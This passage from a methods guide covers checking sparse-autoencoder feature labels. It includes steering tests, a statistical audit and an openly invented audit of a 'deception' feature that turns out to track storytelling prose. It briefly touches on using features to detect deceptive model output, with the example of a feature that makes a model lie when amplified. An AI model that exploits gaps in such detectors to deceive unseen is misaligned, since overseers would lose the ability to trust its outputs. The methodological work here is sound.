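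General damage to the model's output could explain the large losses. Each GPQA question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Two of the steered scores are below that, which suggests the model often failed to give a usable answer. Ma and colleagues report no comparison with random directions, no coherence check and no other steering strength, so we can't tell from the table whether steering affected reasoning or just made the text incoherent. They treat the experiment as supplementary and say that steering performance is not a reliable sign that a feature encodes reasoning.

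Steering at twice the maximum activation did far less damage in Galichin and colleagues' experiments on a different model, so that multiple is not a standard steering strength.

### Interpretability and steering across 90 autoencoders

If good labels identified features that steer well, autoencoders with higher labelling scores should be better for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tested this with 90 autoencoders, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. The team steered with 100 labelled features from each autoencoder while the model followed ordinary instructions. They tried six steering strengths, chose the best on five instructions and scored it on five others.

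A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (*C*), how well it followed the instruction (*I*) and fluency (*F*). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

The score is zero if any rating is zero, so an unreadable answer gets zero even if it strongly expresses the concept. However, no rating distinguishes the concept from the words that usually accompany it.

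Labelling and steering scores were weakly associated, with a Kendall's tau of 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). Kendall's tau is the share of autoencoder pairs that the two scores rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.298 means that the two scores give the same order for about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

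The team then kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. Steering improved, but tau fell to 0.08, with an interval that included zero. These figures compare averages for whole autoencoders, so they can't show whether a feature with a better label steers better than others in the same autoencoder.

The low average steering scores matter more for judging a single label. Before the selection, they were between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2 for the three models. Most features steer poorly under this procedure, so a failure to steer is weak evidence against a label.

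### A minimal procedure

1. Choose prompts on which the unsteered model sometimes shows the concept and sometimes doesn't. When 97% of answers already contain a disclaimer, amplification has almost no room to produce more.
2. Steer in both directions at several strengths, starting with a small fraction of the residual-stream vector's average length. The safe range has to be measured for each feature. Gemma's text stayed mostly intact at −26% of that length and Llama's at +29%, while Qwen's was sound at −32% and mostly broken at +32%.
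3. Repeat every strength with random directions and unrelated features, matching the length of the added vector.
4. Check the outputs for loops, repeated phrases and reduced word variety, and have someone read a sample. Set aside any strength at which most outputs are broken before interpreting the rest.
5. Give the remaining outputs to judges who don't know which were steered, and have them score the concept and its usual style separately.

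For a feature labelled "reconsideration", the last step might produce these scores on invented outputs.

| Output | Reconsideration | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| 14 × 7 = 88. Wait, hmm. Yes, the answer is 88. | No | Yes |
| 14 × 7 = 88. But 7 × 7 = 49, and twice 49 is 98. The answer is 98. | Yes | No |
| 14 × 7 = 88. Wait, 10 × 7 = 70 and 4 × 7 = 28, so the answer is 98. | Yes | Yes |

If amplifying the feature increases only outputs that use wording such as "wait" but leave the answer unchanged, as when 88 stays 88, the feature promotes that wording and the label should name it. If amplification increases corrections without such wording, and does so more than the controls do, that is good evidence that the direction promotes reconsideration. Outputs with both the wording and a correction are ambiguous, because the word "wait" may have prompted the correction.

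Even a clear steering success supports only a claim about what adding the direction does. Anyone who wants to use the feature as a detector still needs the transplant and paraphrase tests, because a feature that makes a model lie when amplified, for example, may be inactive when the model lies without steering.

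## A worked audit, from suspect label to revised label

This example audit is invented, including its numbers. An auditor wants to search a chatbot's conversations for attempts to mislead users. A public directory lists a feature labelled "deception", and the researchers who found it have published their discovery set, the texts they used for contrastive selection. The feature fired on 69.2% of the deceptive texts and 16.4% of the honest ones, a gap of 52.8 percentage points. But 80% of the deceptive texts were fiction, compared with 10% of the honest ones.

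### Fixing the rules first

Before collecting new texts, the auditor writes down how to judge them. All texts will be about the same length, and the feature counts as firing on a text if it is active on at least one token. The auditor will estimate how many percentage points deception adds to the firing rate, separately for fiction and non-fiction. The label "deception" stays if both 95% confidence intervals lie entirely above 30 points and is dropped if either lies entirely below 30. Any other result leaves the label unresolved.

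The figure of 30 reflects what this auditor needs from a detector, and someone with another purpose could reasonably choose a different one. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), a call for shared guidelines, accepts that thresholds can depend on the case and opposes guidelines that impose exact ones. Setting the threshold in advance matters more than its exact value. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, argues that when a claim misses a threshold set in advance, researchers can't quietly restate it in a weaker form. Its evidence is one project's experience, but the crossed results below show how tempting it can be to weaken a claim.

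Minor choices need rules too. When two native speakers corrected the same paraphrase differently, Karne chose one correction based on whether the sentence's index number was odd or even. This rule was fixed before anyone looked at the corrections.

### The crossed set

The auditor collects 400 new texts from 400 separate sources, 100 for each combination of deception and fiction. The non-fiction consists of emails, reports and reviews. Readers who can't see the activations confirm which group each text belongs to. The table shows how often the feature fires.

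| | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 82% | 74% |
| Non-fiction | 18% | 10% |

These four rates reproduce the discovery results once they are weighted by the discovery set's mix of fiction and non-fiction:

$$0.8 \times 82 + 0.2 \times 18 = 69.2, \qquad 0.1 \times 74 + 0.9 \times 10 = 16.4$$

To find the effect of deception, the auditor compares deceptive with honest texts within fiction and within non-fiction, then averages the two differences. The effect of fiction comes from the same four numbers, compared the other way:

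$$\text{Deception: } \frac{(82-74)+(18-10)}{2} = 8, \qquad \text{Fiction: } \frac{(82-18)+(74-10)}{2} = 64$$

The share of fiction differed by 70 points between the deceptive and honest texts in the discovery set. That imbalance contributed 0.7 × 64 = 44.8 points to the original gap, and deception contributed the other 8. Fiction therefore accounted for about 85% of the gap on which the label was based.

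The standard error of the deception effect is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18 + 0.74 \times 0.26 + 0.18 \times 0.82 + 0.10 \times 0.90}{100}} = 0.038$$

or 3.8 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 15.4 points. The fiction effect has the same standard error, so its interval is 56.6 to 71.4.

This formula relies on a normal approximation that can make intervals too narrow. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*), nominal 95% intervals for a single rate contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 items. They recommend Wilson intervals or simple Bayesian ones. A Bayesian version with a uniform prior for each rate gives roughly 0.4 to 15.3 here, so the choice hardly matters. It would matter for a feature that fired on none of 100 texts, because the normal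 formula would give an interval of zero width, while Wilson's would run from 0% to 3.7%.

The auditor's rule uses separate intervals for fiction (−3.4 to 19.4 points) and non-fiction (−1.6 to 17.6 points). Both are entirely below 30, so the auditor drops the label "deception". Without the rule, the auditor could have reported that the feature "responds significantly to deception", because the interval for the average effect excludes zero (*p* = 0.035). That would be true but of little use. If 50 of 1,000 ordinary conversations contain deception, and the feature behaves on all 1,000 as it does on non-fiction, it will flag 9 of the 50 deceptive conversations and 95 of the 950 honest ones, so only 9 of its 104 flags would be right.

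The same arithmetic, applied to the rates for Devbunova's two probes, gives a format effect of about 97 points and a purpose effect of about 2 points after the usual training. After paired training, the format effect is about 3 points and the purpose effect is about 96.

### Other features with the same gap

The discovery set could not have shown which property the feature follows. The table adds two other invented features that would each have produced the same 52.8-point gap.

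| | Audited feature | Label survives | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive fiction | 82% | 64% | 76% |
| Honest fiction | 74% | 14% | 10% |
| Deceptive non-fiction | 18% | 60% | 10% |
| Honest non-fiction | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Gap in the discovery set | 52.8 | 52.8 | 52.8 |
| Deception effect in fiction | 8 | 50 | 66 |
| Deception effect in non-fiction | 8 | 50 | 0 |
| Average fiction effect | 64 | 4 | 33 |

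In the "label survives" column, deception adds 50 points in both kinds of text, and both intervals start above 38. The label passes, but it should be listed with its miss rate of 36% to 40%. In the same 1,000 conversations, this feature would flag 30 of the 50 deceptive conversations and 95 honest ones, so 30 of its 125 flags would be correct.

The feature in the interaction column fires above its background rate of 10% only when a text is both deceptive and fictional. Deception raises its firing rate by 66 points in fiction and 0 points in non-fiction, a difference of 66 points with an interval of about 53 to 79. This difference is more useful than the average effect of 33 points, which describes neither kind of text. A fair label would be "deception in fiction". For auditing real conversations, this feature is worse than the audited one, because it fires equally often on honest and deceptive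 non-fiction.

The auditor needs more texts to detect an interaction than to measure an average effect. For the audited feature, the two estimated deception effects are equal, but the interval for their difference runs from about −15 to 15 points, so the data don't rule out a moderate interaction. Quadrupling the number of texts would halve the interval's width.

### Finding out what the feature follows

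The crossed set results suggest that the feature responds to fiction, but stories differ from emails and reports in many ways. The auditor runs a lexical transplant and two kinds of rewriting to narrow down which differences activate the feature.

| Change to the texts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Add narrative openings to honest non-fiction | 10% | 58% |
| Add unrelated words to honest non-fiction | 10% | 13% |
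| Reword deceptive fiction and keep it fiction | 82% | 77% |
| Retell deceptive fiction as a factual report | 82% | 21% |

A narrative opening might be "Nobody in the harbour had slept", placed before a notice about ferry times. Unrelated words in the same place raise the rate to 13%, so the openings themselves account for about 45 of the 48 points. None of the openings mentions a lie, so storytelling can activate the feature without deception. But the 58% rate with these openings is below the 74% for honest fiction, which suggests that the feature also responds to something later in a story.

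One of the deceptive stories contains this sentence: "'The bridge is down,' said the innkeeper, who had crossed it that morning, and he reached for a room key." A rewording that keeps both the lie and the fiction is "The innkeeper had walked over the bridge at dawn, but he told the traveller it had collapsed." The factual retelling of the same lie is "Complaint 14: hotel staff told a guest that the bridge was closed. They had used it that morning."

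Rewording lowers the rate by only 5 points, so the feature doesn't depend on the exact phrases in the stories. If 8 texts stop activating the feature and 3 start, McNemar's test, which compares those two counts, gives *p* = 0.23, so the drop could easily be chance.

The factual retelling changes the wording as well as the form, so the fair comparison is with the reworded fiction. The rate falls from 77% in the reworded fiction to 21% in the factual retelling, although the lie remains. That is close to the 18% for the original deceptive non-fiction.

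Finally, twelve blind labellers each read passages from general text, sampled across the feature's activation range. Nine describe fiction or storytelling, one describes deception, and two describe something else. The 95% Wilson interval for nine out of twelve runs from 47% to 91%, so even a majority is uncertain. The labellers' descriptions help the auditor find words other people would use for the pattern.

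### Combining the results

These tests measure different things, so the auditor should not count them as votes. The auditor uses the crossed set to decide between deception and fiction, because it is the only test in which the two vary independently. If all twelve labellers had written "deception", the label would still have failed, since deception adds only 8 points. The transplant and the retelling then show which part of fiction matters. If the openings had had no effect, the auditor would have kept "fiction" and looked for the pattern elsewhere in the stories. The labellers' descriptions help only in choosing between labels that fit the other results.

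Like untested languages, other conditions that the auditor has not tested belong in the label as limits on its range. The revised label reads:

> This feature responds to storytelling prose, mainly fiction. It fires on 74% to 82% of short English stories and 10% to 18% of English emails, reports and reviews. Deception raises the rate by about 8 percentage points. The feature has not been tested on memoirs, film scripts, role-play by the model or other languages. It should not be used to detect deception.

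The label "storytelling prose" is safer than "fiction" because the ferry notice with a narrative opening was still mostly factual. Memoirs would be the best next test, since they tell true stories.

The revised label does not cover the effects of steering. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that activations and outputs on observed texts do not in general determine what an intervention will do. If an intervention moves the model's activations in a direction that none of those texts explores, the texts are compatible with an effect of any size or sign. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Switching off the feature ranked first on activation evidence barely changed this probability, while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo et al.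 chose this example after seeing the overall results, but the wider pattern is similar. Among single features whose removal had any effect, the model's gradients predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for activation patterns.

### Testing many features

This auditor tested one feature. If the auditor had tested 100 features, none of which responded to deception, a 5% significance level would produce five false positives on average. The chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

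Two standard corrections deal with this. Holm's method compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/100, the next with 0.05/99 and so on, and stops at the first failure. It keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg method sorts the *p*-values and finds the largest rank *k* at which the *p*-value is at most 0.05 × *k*/100, then accepts the *k* smallest. It allows some false positives but limits their average share of the accepted features to 5%. With 100 candidates, the 8-point effect (*p* = 0.035) would pass Holm's method only if the other 99 had already passed, and Benjamini-Hochberg only if at least 71 features passed in total.

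The correction must cover every comparison made, including unreported ones. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) compared the published scores of nine language models on a test of 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

An auditor who ranks thousands of features on one set of texts and then tests ten of them on a new set needs to correct for only ten comparisons in the second test. Guo and colleagues split their data this way, using 7,063 prompts to select features and 1,755 to evaluate them.

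None of these corrections removes a confound. With 100 deceptive and 100 honest texts in the discovery set, the gap of 52.8 points would be almost nine standard errors from zero, large enough to survive correction for millions of features. The association with deception is real in that set, but most of it comes from fiction.

The same limit applies to more elaborate methods. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tested whether 512 features of Pythia-70M were connected with the sentiment of film reviews. The method gives each feature an artificial copy, a "knockoff", which has similar correlations with the other features but no further information about sentiment. It kept the 129 features that predicted sentiment clearly better than their copies, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries on average. Enkhbayar describes the rest as noise or spurious correlations,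 but a feature can carry signal and still fail the test. The false-discovery guarantee also depends on how well a bell-curve model fits the features' activations, and the fit is doubtful when most values are zero. Even if the guarantee holds, a feature for a word common in favourable reviews could pass as easily as one for approval.

Another useful check is to run the whole analysis where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning experiment in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon. The paper runs a similar test on a language model with random weights and finds components that correlate with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences. Correcting for multiple tests would remove those results, but the paper warns of harder cases, in which an effect is well above chance but just as large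 in a random network.

For the crossed set, the auditor can shuffle the labels "deceptive" and "honest" within fiction and within non-fiction, then recalculate the deception effect. Twenty shuffles are enough to allow a *p*-value below 0.05, because the smallest possible value is then 1/21. The shuffles reuse the recorded activations, so they take almost no extra compute.

### Counting rewordings once

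The interval of 0.6 to 15.4 points depends on having 400 separate sources. If the auditor had found only 25 sources for each group and reworded each to make four texts, the table would still show 100 texts per group. But four versions of the innkeeper's story would tend to either all activate the feature or all fail to, so this cluster would carry less information than four different stories.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula for the loss, called the design effect:

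$$\mathrm{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1)$$

Here *n̄* is the average number of texts per cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between texts in the same cluster. With four versions per cluster and a correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 2.8, so 100 texts give about as much information as 36 independent ones. The interval widens by a factor of √2.8, or about 1.67, and becomes −4.5 to 20.5, so the effect of deception would no longer be distinguishable from zero.

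Losses of this size occur in practice. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examines a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 versions as independent made the standard error 1.88 times too small, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same question. For a reading test with many questions about each passage, the factor was 3.05.

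To allow for clusters, the auditor can use a bootstrap, recalculating the result on many random resamples of whole sources instead of single texts. Karne similarly resampled whole features, because each contributed many cases, and got wider intervals than by resampling the cases separately. These methods still need enough clusters, and *GYROval* cites about 50 as the usual minimum for standard errors that allow for clustering.

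Sharing a source across groups can help, however. If the auditor writes every scenario in four versions (deceptive and honest, each as fiction and as non-fiction), they can estimate the deception effect within each scenario and average the estimates. Differences between scenarios then largely cancel out. If the activations of two versions have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, comparing them within scenarios halves the variance of the difference. The four versions of a scenario still count as one cluster.

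### What to report

A reader should be able to recalculate the result without asking the auditor for anything. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposes machine-readable results for this purpose, so that software can check the scores. For a feature label, the published record should include:

- the model, layer, autoencoder and feature number, and the rule for when the feature counts as firing;
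- the original label, how the researchers found the feature, and how many other features the auditor tested;
- the thresholds, with evidence that the auditor set them before seeing the results;
- every text, with its source, its group and the feature's activation on each token;
- the firing rate in all four groups, with intervals and the number of separate sources as well as texts;
- the transplants and rewordings, including controls, discarded texts and tests that failed;
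- the instructions to the blind labellers and everything they wrote, including the three answers that did not mention fiction;
- the revised label, its tested range, and the explanations that remain open.

A claim that the feature causes deception would need more support. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) recommends that researchers name the assumptions behind such a claim, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed.

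Someone who is only browsing features for ideas can skip most of this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its recommendations because the purpose of such work is to generate hypotheses, not test them. The original label "deception" could have gone into the directory on that basis, marked as a guess based on a set in which most of the lies were in stories.
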